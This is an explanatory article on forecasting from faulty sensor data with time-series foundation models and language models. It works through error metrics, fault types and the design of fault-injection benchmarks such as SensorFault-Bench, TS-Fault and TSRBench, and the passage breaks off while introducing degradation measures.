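# How language models and time-series foundation models forecast from corrupted input data

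## Forecasters, their inputs and the ways data go wrong

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its recorded past values. Organisations use it to schedule staff, buy electricity and stock warehouses. The data come from instruments and the software that collects their readings, and both can fail. Sensors age, transmissions drop out and clocks drift out of sync. Forecasters now include general language models, which take the numbers as text, and time-series foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many series. Both will forecast a series they were not trained on, even if its readings are corrupted.

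### The forecasting task

In an invented example, a sensor on a heating pipe records the temperature once an hour, and the boiler behind it runs in four-hour cycles. The last eight readings, in degrees Celsius, are 20, 24, 30, 26, 21, 25, 32 and 26. These readings are the context, the past values that a forecaster uses to make its prediction. The horizon, the number of future steps to predict, is four. The pipe's true temperatures in those four hours will be 22, 25, 31 and 28.

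A point forecast gives one number for each future hour, while a quantile forecast gives several, each tied to a probability. For the ninth hour, a quantile forecast might give 19 at level 0.1, 21 at level 0.5 and 24 at level 0.9. This means the temperature has a one in ten chance of being below 19, an even chance of being above or below 21, and a one in ten chance of being above 24. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) explain in *t0* that the extra numbers are of practical use because staffing and energy trading depend on how costly the worst plausible outcomes are. A forecaster may also use other series besides the target, such as the outdoor temperature. These are called covariates, and they can contain faults too.

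### Three families of forecaster and two baselines

A prompted language model is a general language model that receives the series as text and continues it. Software then turns the continuation back into numbers. Researchers have designed prompts for this task, such as LST-Prompt (2024), which is cited in *TimeRSI* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026). TimeRSI instead uses a language model as a coding agent that writes and revises programs around a numerical forecaster.

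A time-series foundation model works on the numbers directly. Its developers pretrain it once on many series, and users apply it to a new dataset without training it on that data (zero-shot). *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes Google's latest such model, which has 330 million parameters and was pretrained on more than a trillion time points. TimesFM-3 rescales each series using that series' own statistics (instance normalisation). It then cuts the series into patches, blocks of 32 consecutive steps that the network processes as single units, and outputs nine quantiles for each step of the horizon. Chronos-2 from Amazon, Toto 2.0 from Datadog and TiRex-2 from NXAI work in broadly the same way, though TiRex-2 uses a recurrent network and the others use transformers. The eight pipe readings would fill a quarter of one patch. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026)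 reports that the TimesFM-3 software pads such a short context with zeros on the left and masks the padding.

A dataset-trained model learns its parameters from earlier data in the dataset it will forecast. Examples are DLinear (a linear model), the GRU (a recurrent network) and PatchTST (a transformer over patches). Meyer and colleagues point out that such models generalise poorly beyond their own dataset, but this training may help when the input is faulty. In principle, a dataset-trained model has learned from months of readings from the same sensor, whereas a zero-shot model's only information about what is normal for that sensor comes from the context, which contains the fault. PatchTST loses some of this advantage because it normalises each context by that context's own statistics.

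Two naive forecasts serve as baselines. One repeats the last value, and the other repeats the last season. With $y_T$ the latest reading, $m$ the length of the season and $h \le m$ the number of steps ahead, they are

$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_T \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat y_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m}.$$

For the pipe, the last-value forecast is 26 for all four hours and the seasonal one is 21, 25, 32 and 26. Neither method is easy to beat. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, ran Chronos-2 on clean data with a six-hour horizon. The model only matched the last-value forecast on fine-particle pollution in Beijing, and did worse than that forecast on a wind turbine's power output.

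### Measures of error

The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the size of the misses over the $H$ steps of the horizon, and the mean squared error (MSE) averages their squares:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|, \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} (y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h})^2 .$$

For the pipe, the last-value forecast misses by 4, 1, 5 and 2 degrees, which gives an MAE of 3.0 and an MSE of 11.5. The seasonal forecast has an MAE of 1.0 and an MSE of 1.5. The last-value forecast is three times as bad by MAE but nearly eight times as bad by MSE, because squaring gives large misses more weight. Faults often produce a few very large misses, so the choice of measure can change how serious a fault appears.

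Both depend on the unit of measurement. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) removes it by dividing the MAE by the average change from one season to the next within the context:

$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{\mathrm{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

The pipe's readings differ from those four hours earlier by 1, 1, 2 and 0 degrees, so the divisor is 1 and the two forecasts score 3.0 and 1.0. A fault in the context can also corrupt the divisor. If the seventh reading jumps from 32 to 52, the divisor rises from 1 to 6, and the unchanged last-value forecast appears to improve from 3.0 to 0.5. Anyone who scores forecasts made from faulty data therefore has to compute the divisor from the clean record.

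Quantile forecasts need a measure for the whole predicted distribution. The pinball loss scores one quantile. For level $q$, forecast $\hat y^q$ and outcome $y$ it is

$$\rho_q(y-\hat y^q) = (y-\hat y^q)\,\bigl(q-\mathbf{1}\{y<\hat y^q\}\bigr),$$

so that at level 0.9 an outcome above the forecast costs nine times as much as one equally far below it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels, and benchmarks approximate it by averaging over a few:

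$$\mathrm{CRPS} = 2\int_0^1 \rho_q(y-\hat y^q)\,dq \;\approx\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} 2\,\rho_q(y-\hat y^q).$$

For the ninth hour, with its true value of 22, the forecast of 19, 21 and 24 scores 0.67. Widening it to 15, 21 and 30 doubles the score to 1.33, although the median and therefore the absolute error are unchanged. Lower is better, so the CRPS penalizes wide forecasts as well as inaccurate ones. Leaderboards rescale it to compare series with different scales. GIFT-Eval and TIME, two widely used benchmarks, divide it by the magnitude of the outcomes. The fev-bench benchmark divides it by the same seasonal differences as the MASE and calls the result the scaled quantile loss.

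### Where the models stand on clean data

*fev-bench* (2025) compares forecasters by win rate and skill score. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean, across 100 tasks, of the ratio of a model's loss to the seasonal naive forecast's loss. A score of 0% therefore means the same loss as the naive forecast, and 50% means half that loss. In a comparison of released zero-shot models that Meyer and colleagues published on 22 September 2026, TimesFM-3 has the highest skill score (48.7%), followed by Chronos-2 (47.3%), their own t0-beta (46.7%), TiRex-2 (45.5%) and the largest Toto 2.0 (44.4%). *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on a model for tabular data, gives the same order for the four models other than t0-beta.

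The gaps between the top models are small. *TiRex-2* (2026) reports that its model beats Chronos-2 on 51% of tasks, even though Chronos-2 has the higher skill score. Size does not determine the ranking either, since *Toto 2.0* (2026) describes models of up to 2.5 billion parameters, many times the size of TimesFM-3. The ranking may already be out of date, because *Timestral* (2026), which presents a family of models from Mistral, claims the first two places on fev-bench, GIFT-Eval and TIME for its two largest versions, though this is the developers' own result.

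The gap to older methods is much larger. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that its model's skill score on the scaled quantile loss is 15.1 points above that of the best dataset-trained entry. In the fev-bench results listed by Liu and colleagues, their own TimeRSI ranks first with 51.2%, though fev-bench had not yet accepted their submission. PatchTST scores 30.1%, automatic ARIMA, a classical statistical method, scores 21.3%, and the last-value forecast scores −45.4%.

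There are reasons to discount these scores somewhat. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) warns of weak statistical baselines and of test data already used to train the models. He cites Meyer, Kaltenpoth, Zalipski and Müller (2025), who found that 22 foundation models had, between them, trained on all but 6% of 401 evaluation datasets. Ebrahim and colleagues avoided this overlap by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes. In their tests, TimesFM-3's error never exceeded 1.31 times that of the best method in any scenario, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best in at least one scenario. But on seasonal series with four or more cycles of history, automatic ARIMA was 21 to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3.

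Leaderboards don't measure how much faulty data worsens a model's forecasts, because they score each model on the series as recorded and don't rerun it on a damaged copy. Hyndman lists the handling of irregular and missing data among the things benchmarks rarely report.

### Kinds of fault

Windmann and colleagues classify sensor faults by whether they change a record's values, timing or availability. The table gives the MAE of the two naive forecasts, measured against the true future values, when each kind of fault is added to the pipe's record.

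| Fault | Recorded readings, hours 1 to 8 | MAE, last value | MAE, last season |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 24, 30, 26, 21, 25, 32, 26 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Noise | 22, 21, 31, 29, 19, 25, 35, 24 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Spike | 20, 24, 30, 26, 21, 25, 52, 26 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Drift, constant | 23, 27, 33, 29, 24, 28, 35, 29 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Drift, growing | 20, 24, 31, 27, 23, 27, 35, 29 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Attenuation | 23, 25, 28, 26, 23.5, 25.5, 29, 26 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
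| Stretch | 20, 24, 30, 26, 23.5, 21, 23, 25 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Compression | 20, 24, 30, 26, 25, 26, 26, 26 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Delay of one hour | 26, 20, 24, 30, 26, 21, 25, 32 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Gap, marked as missing | 20, 24, 30, –, –, –, 32, 26 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Gap filled with the last value, or stuck sensor | 20, 24, 30, 30, 30, 30, 32, 26 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Value faults change the readings but not their positions in time. Noise adds a random amount to every reading, and a spike adds a large amount to one. Drift usually means an error that grows as a sensor ages, but Windmann and colleagues use the term for a constant offset, so the table has a row for each. Offsets in the aerospace literature they draw on range from 1.2 to 60% of the nominal value. Attenuation shrinks the signal's swings. Windmann and colleagues centre the readings on the training mean before scaling them down, so the fault pulls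 every reading towards that mean. The table uses a mean of 26 and a factor of one half; reported gain errors range from 0.3 to 0.7.

Timing faults put readings at the wrong times. In factories and industrial control systems, they are caused by poor timestamps, communication delays and unsynchronised clocks. In the stretched record, the last four hours run at half speed, with interpolated values between the readings. The compressed record runs at double speed and repeats the last reading when no more are available. In the delayed record, every reading is correct but one hour late. This delay raises the seasonal forecast's error from 1.0 to 4.5, more than any value fault in the table except the spike.

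Availability faults remove information. Lost transmissions or maintenance can cause gaps, which often affect all channels at once. A stuck sensor keeps reporting its last valid value.

How much a fault affects a forecast also depends on which part of the context the forecaster uses. The last-value forecast uses only hour 8, so the spike in hour 7 does not change it. The same 20-degree spike in hour 8 would raise its error from 3.0 to 19.5.

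### Flagged and silent faults

The last two rows of the table cover the same three lost hours. When the record marks those hours as missing, the seasonal forecast can replace the two lost values it needs with values from the previous cycle, and its error is 1.5. When software has filled the gap with the last valid reading, the forecast copies the filled values and its error is 4.0. The marked gap is a flagged fault, and the filled gap is a silent one because its values look like ordinary readings.

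Many time-series foundation models accept a validity mask, a second input channel that marks which steps the sensor observed. Windmann and colleagues fill their simulated gaps and pass no mask, so their results don't show how models that could use one would perform with it. They add that a mask would help only with gaps. A stuck sensor still reports plausible values, which are flagged only if a separate fault detector catches them.

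Whether an outage is flagged or silent therefore depends on the software between sensor and forecaster. Published datasets have been through such software too. Windmann and colleagues use a Beijing pollution series as clean data, but its target variable had gaps of up to 24 hours before they filled them. Of the values they score forecasts against, 1.34% are filled in.

### Faults and real changes

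A fault here means an error in the recorded data that leaves the true future value unchanged. Suppose the pipe's readings run 3 degrees higher from hour 5 onwards: 20, 24, 30, 26, 24, 28, 35, 29. If the sensor has slipped, the true future is still 22, 25, 31 and 28, and a forecaster should discount the jump. If someone has turned up the boiler, the future is 25, 28, 34 and 31, and a forecaster should follow the jump. The seasonal forecast follows it, so its MAE is 2.5 if the sensor is at fault and 1.0 if the change is real. Subtracting the 3 degrees first gives 1.0 and 3.5. The eight readings are the same in both cases, so a forecaster needs outside evidence, such as a second sensor or a maintenance log, to tell which treatment is right.

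Some tests of forecasters include real changes, while others include only faults in the data. One of the nine processes used by Ebrahim and colleagues jumps by ten times the size of the noise 70% of the way through the context. This jump is real, so the values to be predicted continue from the new level. Windmann and colleagues instead add a constant offset to the input and leave the target unchanged. A forecaster that treated every jump as a fault would do well on the second test and badly on the first, so making a forecaster robust to faults can also make it slower to adapt to real changes. Windmann and colleagues exclude real changes from their scores because they would need a simulator of the plant to work out what values would have followed.

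Later readings do not always show whether a fault or a real change caused the earlier ones. If the slipped sensor is not put back, it will record 25, 28, 34 and 31 over the next four hours, exactly as it would have if the boiler were hotter, and a forecaster that copied the fault would score well. Experimenters avoid this problem by adding the fault to a trusted record themselves and leaving the later readings unchanged.

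## How test faults are built and injected

To test a forecaster on faulty data, experimenters first cut a window from a trusted record and split it into a context $X$ and the true future $Y$ that followed. They choose a kind of fault, its severity and the readings it will affect, then change those readings to get a corrupted context $X'$. The same forecaster makes one forecast from $X$ and one from $X'$, and the experimenters score both against $Y$. In the pipe example, the two runs differ only by a 20-degree spike, so the spike accounts for the whole increase in the seasonal forecast's mean absolute error, from 1.0 to 6.0.

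Three benchmarks from 2026 build on this procedure. Windmann and colleagues released SensorFault-Bench in May, and Zhao, Xu and colleagues released TS-Fault in June, in a paper of the same name. TSRBench comes from Kim, Park and colleagues' ICLR 2026 paper, *Local Geometry Attention for Time Series Forecasting under Realistic Corruptions*. The benchmarks differ in the size and placement of their faults. SensorFault-Bench and TS-Fault both treat the unaltered future as the correct answer, but this choice is disputable for the TS-Fault faults that imitate changes in the process itself.

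### Choosing the clean windows

SensorFault-Bench uses four hourly datasets, and every context is 96 hours long. On two datasets, models forecast one series six hours ahead. They predict fine-particle pollution at a Beijing station from 12 input channels, and a wind turbine's power output from 65. On the other two, they forecast every channel 96 hours ahead. ETTh1 has seven measurements from an electricity transformer, and Traffic has data from 862 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Windmann and colleagues train models on the first 60% of each record, tune them on the next 20% and take test windows from the last 20%. They tune on clean data only, because an operator doesn't know in advance which fault will occur.

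TS-Fault uses longer contexts of 336 steps and a forecast horizon of 96. Its six datasets are ETTh1, three related series from electrical transformers, a 321-channel record of electricity load and a 21-channel weather record. The scripts supplied with TSRBench corrupt the same six datasets.

The "clean" data are the original recordings after some selection. For the Beijing task, Windmann and colleagues split each station's record wherever the pollution reading was missing for more than a day or another channel was missing for more than three days. They kept the station with the longest remaining stretch, provided it resembled the others. For the turbine, they dropped every channel with a long outage. The dropped channels all had gaps of more than 35 days, and no retained channel had a gap longer than 20 hours. This selection gives a trustworthy baseline but removes the sensors that failed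 most.

Another problem is that public test data overlaps with pretraining data. Zhao and colleagues argue that fault injection helps, because a model that has memorised the clean series was not trained on the faulty version. This only partly solves the problem, because the target is still the clean future values, and a model that has memorised them could ignore the fault and score well.

### Severity in SensorFault-Bench

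SensorFault-Bench has eight scored faults, and a single number $s$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each. The fault's parameter moves in a straight line from a harmless value to the strongest tested one:

$$\theta(s) = \theta^{\min} + s\,(\theta^{\max}-\theta^{\min}).$$

Windmann and colleagues first rescale every channel using its mean and standard deviation in the training data, so they can state the size of most value faults in standard deviations. The table gives the endpoints, and its last column gives the severities of the pipe faults from the previous section, assuming the pipe's training data have a standard deviation of 4 degrees.

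| Fault | What severity changes | At $s=0$ | At $s=1$ | Severity of the pipe example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift (constant) | Offset, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Attenuation | Factor applied to the signal | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Noise | Standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 1 | about 0.56 |
| Spike | Height, in standard deviations | 0 | 7.5 | 0.67 |
| Stretch | Slowing factor over half the window | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |
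| Compression | Same factor, below 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Stuck sensor | Frozen share of the window | 0 | 1 | 0.29 to 0.43 |
| Gap in all channels | Missing share of the window | 0 | 0.5 | 0.57 to 0.86 |

Severity ratings cannot be compared across fault types. Three frozen hours out of eight are rated fairly mild for a stuck sensor but fairly severe for a gap, even though the recorded values are identical.

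For every test window and fault, Windmann and colleagues draw a new severity uniformly at random, then average the errors. They don't test only at $s=1$ because two models may be equally bad there even if one starts to fail at a much lower severity. *Baguan-TS* (2026), which presents a forecasting model, uses a fixed grid of severities instead. Its developers add white, random-walk or periodic noise to an electricity-price series at eight levels, from zero to one standard deviation of the series. A rival model, TabPFN-TS, was the most accurate without noise but deteriorated sharply once white noise reached a tenth of a standard deviation. The grid reveals this threshold, which an average over severities would hide.

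For every fault except the gap, severity also determines how many channels are faulty. With $m$ continuous channels, the number affected at any severity above zero is

$$k(s) = 1 + \bigl\lfloor s\,(\lceil m/2\rceil - 1)\bigr\rfloor ,$$

which rises from one channel to half of them. The Beijing data have 11 continuous channels, because the wind direction is a code that Windmann and colleagues leave alone. At most six can therefore be faulty, and the average over all severities is three. Since the draw is random, the pollution sensor itself is among the faulty channels in only 3 of 11 cases, or 27%. A forecaster that reads nothing but past pollution makes the same forecast twice in the other 73%. The average score for these faults therefore understates the harm when the sensor being forecast is the one that fails. It also rewards models that can use the healthy channels to recognise or outweigh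 a faulty one, which is a reasonable thing to reward. Windmann and colleagues include a separate check in which the share of faulty channels stays fixed.

The endpoints are only partly based on measurements. For noise, Windmann and colleagues draw on earlier work that injected 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times the local standard deviation over periods from under 15 minutes to over six hours. Their own noise is at most one standard deviation but lasts for the whole 96 hours. No field data support the stretch and compression factors or the limit of half the channels. For the channel limit, they cite a buoy on which a low battery disturbed every temperature sensor at once. They describe the upper endpoints as deliberately strong stress settings, and anyone with fault records from a particular plant can substitute values based on those records.

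### Keeping test faults out of training

Developers can train a model on artificially corrupted data to make it more robust. If they used the same eight faults for training and testing, a good score might only mean that the model had learned the injection rules. Windmann and colleagues therefore reserve seven other fault families for training. These are a linear drift, a curved drift, a constant gain of up to 2, a gain that grows over time, two ways of cutting off extreme values, and short bursts of packet loss. These families follow different rules from the scored faults, but some have similar effects. For example, packet loss fills the lost steps with the last valid reading, as the stuck sensor and the gap do, so a model trained on it has already seen flat stretches.

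As another safeguard for TS-Fault, Zhao and colleagues suggest publishing each fault's parameters but scoring models on combinations of settings that no participant has seen.

### Severity fitted to the data in TSRBench

TSRBench scales its faults to each column's own extremes, because a spike of 7.5 standard deviations may be absurd for one series and ordinary for another. According to its documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the program standardises a column and analyses the tail of its distribution with an algorithm called SPOT. Given a small probability $q$, SPOT estimates the value that the column would exceed with that probability, and the program uses this value to scale the fault. A lower $q$ gives a larger fault. If a column were normally distributed, the mildest level ($q=0.0016$) would correspond to about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean and the most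 severe ($q=0.0001$) to about 3.7. A column with more frequent extremes would get larger faults.

The two main faults are the level shift, which displaces readings by a constant amount for several steps, and the exponential spike, which rises and falls over a few steps. Their start times follow a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate, and their durations follow a geometric distribution. Both faults become more frequent, longer and larger over five severity levels. The settings imply that level shifts displace about 1.2% of readings at level 1 and about 12% at level 5. At level 1, roughly half of 336-step contexts would contain no level shift, so the average damage at that level includes both corrupted and untouched contexts. The package can also produce one-step impulses, Gaussian noise and gaps filled with zeros.

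The program writes a corrupted copy of the whole file, including the stretches used as targets. For a fault-injection test, users have to take the contexts from the copy and the targets from the original. *SACQ* (2026), a paper on long-horizon forecasting, describes applying the corruptions at inference time, so the models are trained on clean data.

Kim and colleagues call these corruptions "realistic, statistically-grounded". The statistics ground the size of the faults by keeping a displaced reading near the range of values the series has reached before, which also makes the fault hard to spot. But the extremes that set this range are mostly real events, such as cold snaps or demand peaks, and a broken sensor can exceed them. Windmann and colleagues, for example, mention spikes that occur when software decodes an out-of-range reading as an extreme number. Fitting the amplitudes also does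 not make the rates and durations in TSRBench realistic, because those are preset.

### Faults with internal structure in TS-Fault

Zhao and colleagues object to noise and random gaps for a different reason. Such tests disturb each reading and each channel independently, while real failures have a shape in time and spread between channels. They define a fault operator, a function that turns a clean context into a faulty one:

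$$X' = \mathcal{T}_\Theta(X).$$

The parameters $\Theta$ are quantities an engineer would recognise, such as when the fault starts, how long it lasts, how large it is and which channels it affects. The operators fall into four modes, according to whether they corrupt the observations or change the mechanism that generates the data, and whether they affect single series or the relations between series.

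The observation fault in a single series is the *time-warped shock*. The operator adds a short event (an impulse, a decaying burst or a brief flat shift) to a stretch of the context, then moves, stretches or unevenly distorts that stretch in time. This imitates a sensor that spikes and whose readings are then delayed by a buffer.

Its multivariate counterpart is the *dependency-fracture shock*. The operator finds the channels most strongly correlated with each other, allowing for time lags, and adds a common event to all of them. It picks one as the leader and estimates the delay and strength with which each of the others normally follows it. It then gives the followers a wrong delay or strength, sometimes with the sign reversed, but each channel still looks plausible on its own.

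In *regime-transition missingness*, the operator changes the behaviour of a series from a switching time $\tau$ onwards. It splits the series into trend $T_t$, seasonal cycle $S_t$ and remainder $R_t$, and replaces them with

$$\tilde T_t = T_t + \Delta_\beta (t-\tau) + \Delta_b, \qquad \tilde S_t = a_s\,S_{\phi(t)}, \qquad \tilde R_t = c_r R_t .$$

The operator changes the slope and level of the trend, the size and timing of the cycle, and the spread of the remainder, with a smooth transition from the old behaviour to the new. It then deletes blocks of readings, mostly around the transition and in volatile stretches, and fills in the gaps. Zhao and colleagues intend this to imitate a power grid that goes into emergency operation while its monitoring drops out.

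The last mode is the *cascading sensor-to-system failure*. The operator identifies upstream channels, those whose history most improves predictions of other channels, and makes them drift, saturate, round coarsely or stick. The error reaches the downstream channels after a delay, at a given strength, and fades exponentially. Downstream readings also go missing, more often where the error is larger.

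Each mode has five difficulty levels. Difficulty is a weighted sum of four terms. For the time-warped shock, these are the size of the event, the distortion in time, the importance of the affected stretch to a forecaster, and the link between event and distortion. All four increase with each level. Errors grow steadily with difficulty, which Zhao and colleagues take as confirmation that the scale works. For the time-warped shock, this finding is partly circular, because one of the four terms already measures how much a forecast depends on the affected readings.

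The benchmark combines six datasets, four modes and five levels into 120 configurations. Each configuration has 20 pairs of clean and faulty windows, for a total of 2,400 pairs. Twenty pairs are few for the two mechanism modes, where results vary widely. By contrast, Windmann and colleagues draw 10,000 test windows per task in their additional experiments on ETTh1.

The faults in the two mechanism modes are also very large. We can gauge their size from the last-value forecast, which a fault can change only by changing the last reading. Averaged over datasets and modes, its mean squared error is 1.24 on clean data, 12.2 at the mildest level and 283.6 at the most severe. The square roots are 1.1, 3.5 and 16.8, so at the most severe level the last reading typically misses the future by 15 times as much as it does on clean data. These averages include the two observation modes, which hardly affect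 this forecast, so the mechanism modes must shift the last reading even more than the averages suggest. If the errors are in standard deviations, as is usual for these datasets, the largest lasting offset in SensorFault-Bench (0.75) is much smaller. The five levels of TS-Fault therefore range from severe to extreme for the mechanism modes and provide little evidence about small faults.

### Where the fault falls

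Windmann and colleagues apply drift, attenuation and noise to the whole context and place other faults at random. A randomly placed fault of length $l$ in a context of length $n$ can start at any step from 2 to $n-l+1$ with equal probability. They exclude step 1 so that a stuck sensor always has an earlier reading to repeat.

This rule rarely produces an important case, a fault that is still present when the forecast is made. A fault of length $l$ has $n-l$ possible starting points, and only one of them makes it last that long. For a 48-hour gap in a 96-hour context, the chance is 1 in 48. Averaged over all severities, the gap reaches the last hour in about 1.4% of tests, and a stuck sensor is still stuck at that point in about 5.4% of the cases where it is faulty. SensorFault-Bench's averages for these two faults therefore contain little information about forecasting while a sensor is still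 down.

A fault's position matters because forecasters don't weigh all readings equally. *Taming the Recent-Data Bias*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that existing methods rely too heavily on the most recent observations, which makes them vulnerable to faults in those observations. The last-value forecast is the extreme case because it uses only the final reading. A one-step spike at a random position in a 96-hour context changes it once in 95 tests.

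Zhao and colleagues reject random placement because they think it would reduce the benchmark to a noise test. They score candidate stretches $W$ of the context for their importance and choose one at random from the highest-scoring:

$$S(W) = \lambda_1 S_{\mathrm{cp}}(W) + \lambda_2 S_{\mathrm{per}}(W) + \lambda_3 S_{\mathrm{var}}(W) + \lambda_4 S_{\mathrm{pred}}(W).$$

$S_{\mathrm{cp}}$ looks for change points. It fits a simple predictor to each half of the stretch and measures how badly each predicts the other half. $S_{\mathrm{per}}$ is high near the peaks and troughs of the dominant cycle, and $S_{\mathrm{var}}$ is high where the series fluctuates strongly. $S_{\mathrm{pred}}$ hides the stretch from a reference forecaster and measures how far the forecast moves:

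$$S_{\mathrm{pred}}(W) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_h \,\bigl\| \hat y_{L+h} - \hat y^{(\setminus W)}_{L+h} \bigr\|^2 ,$$

where $L$ is the length of the context, $\hat y^{(\setminus W)}$ is the forecast without the stretch and the $\alpha_h$ are weights on the steps of the horizon. The weights $\lambda$ differ between modes. The time-warped shock favours volatile and influential stretches, while the regime mode favours change points and puts its switch near the end of the context.

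The choice of reference forecaster affects the test. If the reference were the pipe's last-value forecast, $S_{\mathrm{pred}}$ would be zero for every stretch that leaves out hour 8. With the seasonal forecast, it could be nonzero for a stretch that includes any of hours 5 to 8. A fault at the point that matters most to one model may therefore miss the readings that another depends on.

Placing faults at random estimates the average harm from a fault that can occur at any time, while placing them at critical points comes closer to the worst case. Real faults may coincide with the readings a forecaster needs without being targeted at them, since a storm or an overload can disturb the process and the sensors together. Zhao and colleagues want to reproduce this situation. Because of this difference in placement, averages from SensorFault-Bench and TS-Fault would differ even if the models and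 the faults were the same.

### What counts as the right answer

All four modes of TS-Fault change only the context. The target is still the future from the original record. This is questionable for the regime mode, which rewrites recent history as if the process had changed. The target doesn't reflect that change, so a forecaster that follows the latest data is bound to be wrong.

For example, suppose the pipe's readings rise by one extra degree per hour from hour 5, giving 20, 24, 30, 26, 22, 27, 35 and 30. If the sensor is at fault, the true temperatures over the next four hours are still 22, 25, 31 and 28. If someone has turned up the boiler and the rise continues, they are 27, 31, 38 and 36.

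| Forecast | Values | MAE, faulty sensor | MAE, real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the new trend | 27, 31, 38, 36 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Repeat the last four hours | 22, 27, 35, 30 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Repeat the first four hours | 20, 24, 30, 26 | 1.5 | 8.0 |

The order of the three forecasts reverses. In the regime mode, a forecaster that extrapolated the new trend perfectly would have an error of $\Delta_\beta(L+h-\tau)+\Delta_b$ at step $h$, ignoring changes to the cycle and the remainder. The experimenters choose all of these numbers. The error grows with every step of a 96-step horizon, and squaring magnifies it.

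Zhao and colleagues argue that the fixed target isolates robustness to the input. A model scores well if it predicts the real future from the damaged record, and gains nothing by forecasting the damage. They say the regime mode tests whether a model recovers that future or extrapolates a "spurious new regime". If the new regime is spurious, the target is correct, and the mode simulates a monitoring system that reports a false trend. But their motivating example, a grid in emergency operation, is a real change, and they introduce the mode as one where the process generating the data changes.

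The defence works only for false trends. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that, where regime changes are common, choosing a model by its accuracy on clean data can be worse than choosing at random. Their experiment can't support this, because in a real regime change the models that followed the new data would have been right. The regime mode measures how strongly a forecaster follows large recent changes.

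The cascading mode has a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues describe faults that change the true state of downstream equipment, as when a controller reacts to a false reading. Such a change should also alter the equipment's future values, but the forecast target stays the same. Windmann and colleagues score neither cascades nor real process changes. Their constant drift also penalises a model for relying on the recorded level, but the unchanged target is correct in that case because a miscalibrated sensor does not alter the physical future.

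To test whether a model adapts to real changes, experimenters can alter the future values as well as the input. *DBCM* (2026), a paper on models that adapt while in use, reports results on TTFBench, a benchmark built this way. TTFBench leaves the training data unchanged and adds trends, cycles, abrupt regime changes and noise to the entire test portion of a dataset. Contexts and targets then follow the same altered process, so adapting improves a model's forecasts. Because the added noise also ends up in the targets, TTFBench is unsuitable for measuring the effect of sensor faults. A fair assessment of a forecaster needs both this kind of test and one that alters only the input, with changes of the same size in each.

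### One fault or several

SensorFault-Bench applies one fault at a time, so any loss of accuracy can be traced to that fault. Real outages often combine faults, and the effects don't just add together. Suppose the pipe's sensor spikes by 20 degrees in hour 4 and then sticks at that reading for three hours. The record becomes 20, 24, 30, 46, 46, 46, 46, 26, and the seasonal forecast's error rises from 1.0 to 15.5. The spike alone would leave the error at 1.0, because the forecast doesn't use hour 4, and the stuck sensor alone would raise it to 3.0.

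The order of the faults also affects the error. If the experimenter applies the stuck-sensor fault first and then adds the spike, the record is 20, 24, 30, 46, 26, 26, 26, 26 and the error is only 3.0. Zhao and colleagues allow their operators to be chained and treat the order as another test parameter, but they leave systematic experiments with chains of modes to future work. Two of their modes already combine several faults, since the regime mode includes missing blocks and the cascade includes secondary dropouts.

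TSRBench has a combined setting that puts level shifts, spikes and impulses into one series. The program keeps them from overlapping, so each reading has at most one fault, even when the context contains several. This rules out cases such as a spike that a stuck sensor then repeats for hours.

### Synthetic and recorded faults

All three benchmarks use synthetic faults, so the experimenter knows the clean context, the true future and the exact severity, and can repeat the same fault for every model. However, someone has to decide what a fault looks like. Windmann and colleagues include a fault only if domain experts or studies of sensor data document it, if it recurs in practice, and if it can change the recorded history. Zhao and colleagues base their fault modes on documented failures in energy, finance and medicine, and argue that a test is valid if the structure of its faults is right,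 even if no such incident took place. Neither group establishes how often a fault occurs or how large it usually is, so an average over uniformly drawn severities does not estimate the average loss an operator should expect.

Windmann and colleagues present their benchmark as a way to screen models before use, and want operators to validate the results against faults recorded in their own systems. They suggest field studies that compare how models rank under simulated and recorded faults. If the rankings agreed, simulated tests alone would be enough to choose a model.

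Recorded faults are harder to use than injected ones because experimenters don't have the readings that a healthy sensor would have recorded during the failure. If the sensor recovered before the forecast period began, they can score forecasts against its later readings and rank models by their error on the faulty data. But without the missing readings, they can't measure how much accuracy each model lost. If the sensor was still faulty during the forecast period, they also need a second instrument that measured the same quantity.

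## How the loss of accuracy is measured

A fault-injection test gives two errors for each forecaster, a clean error and a fault-time error. Experimenters can take the difference or the ratio of the two, and can summarise many tests by the mean, the median or the worst result. These choices can change which model looks most robust. They also determine whether TS-Fault supports its main claim that forecasters with higher accuracy on clean data are less robust to faults.

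### Differences, ratios and percentages

Let $E_c$ be a forecaster's clean error and $E_p$ its error under fault $p$. The absolute degradation, the degradation ratio and the relative degradation in per cent are

$$\Delta_p = E_p - E_c, \qquad r_p = \frac{E_p}{E_c}, \qquad \mathrm{RD}_p = 100\,(r_p - 1).$$

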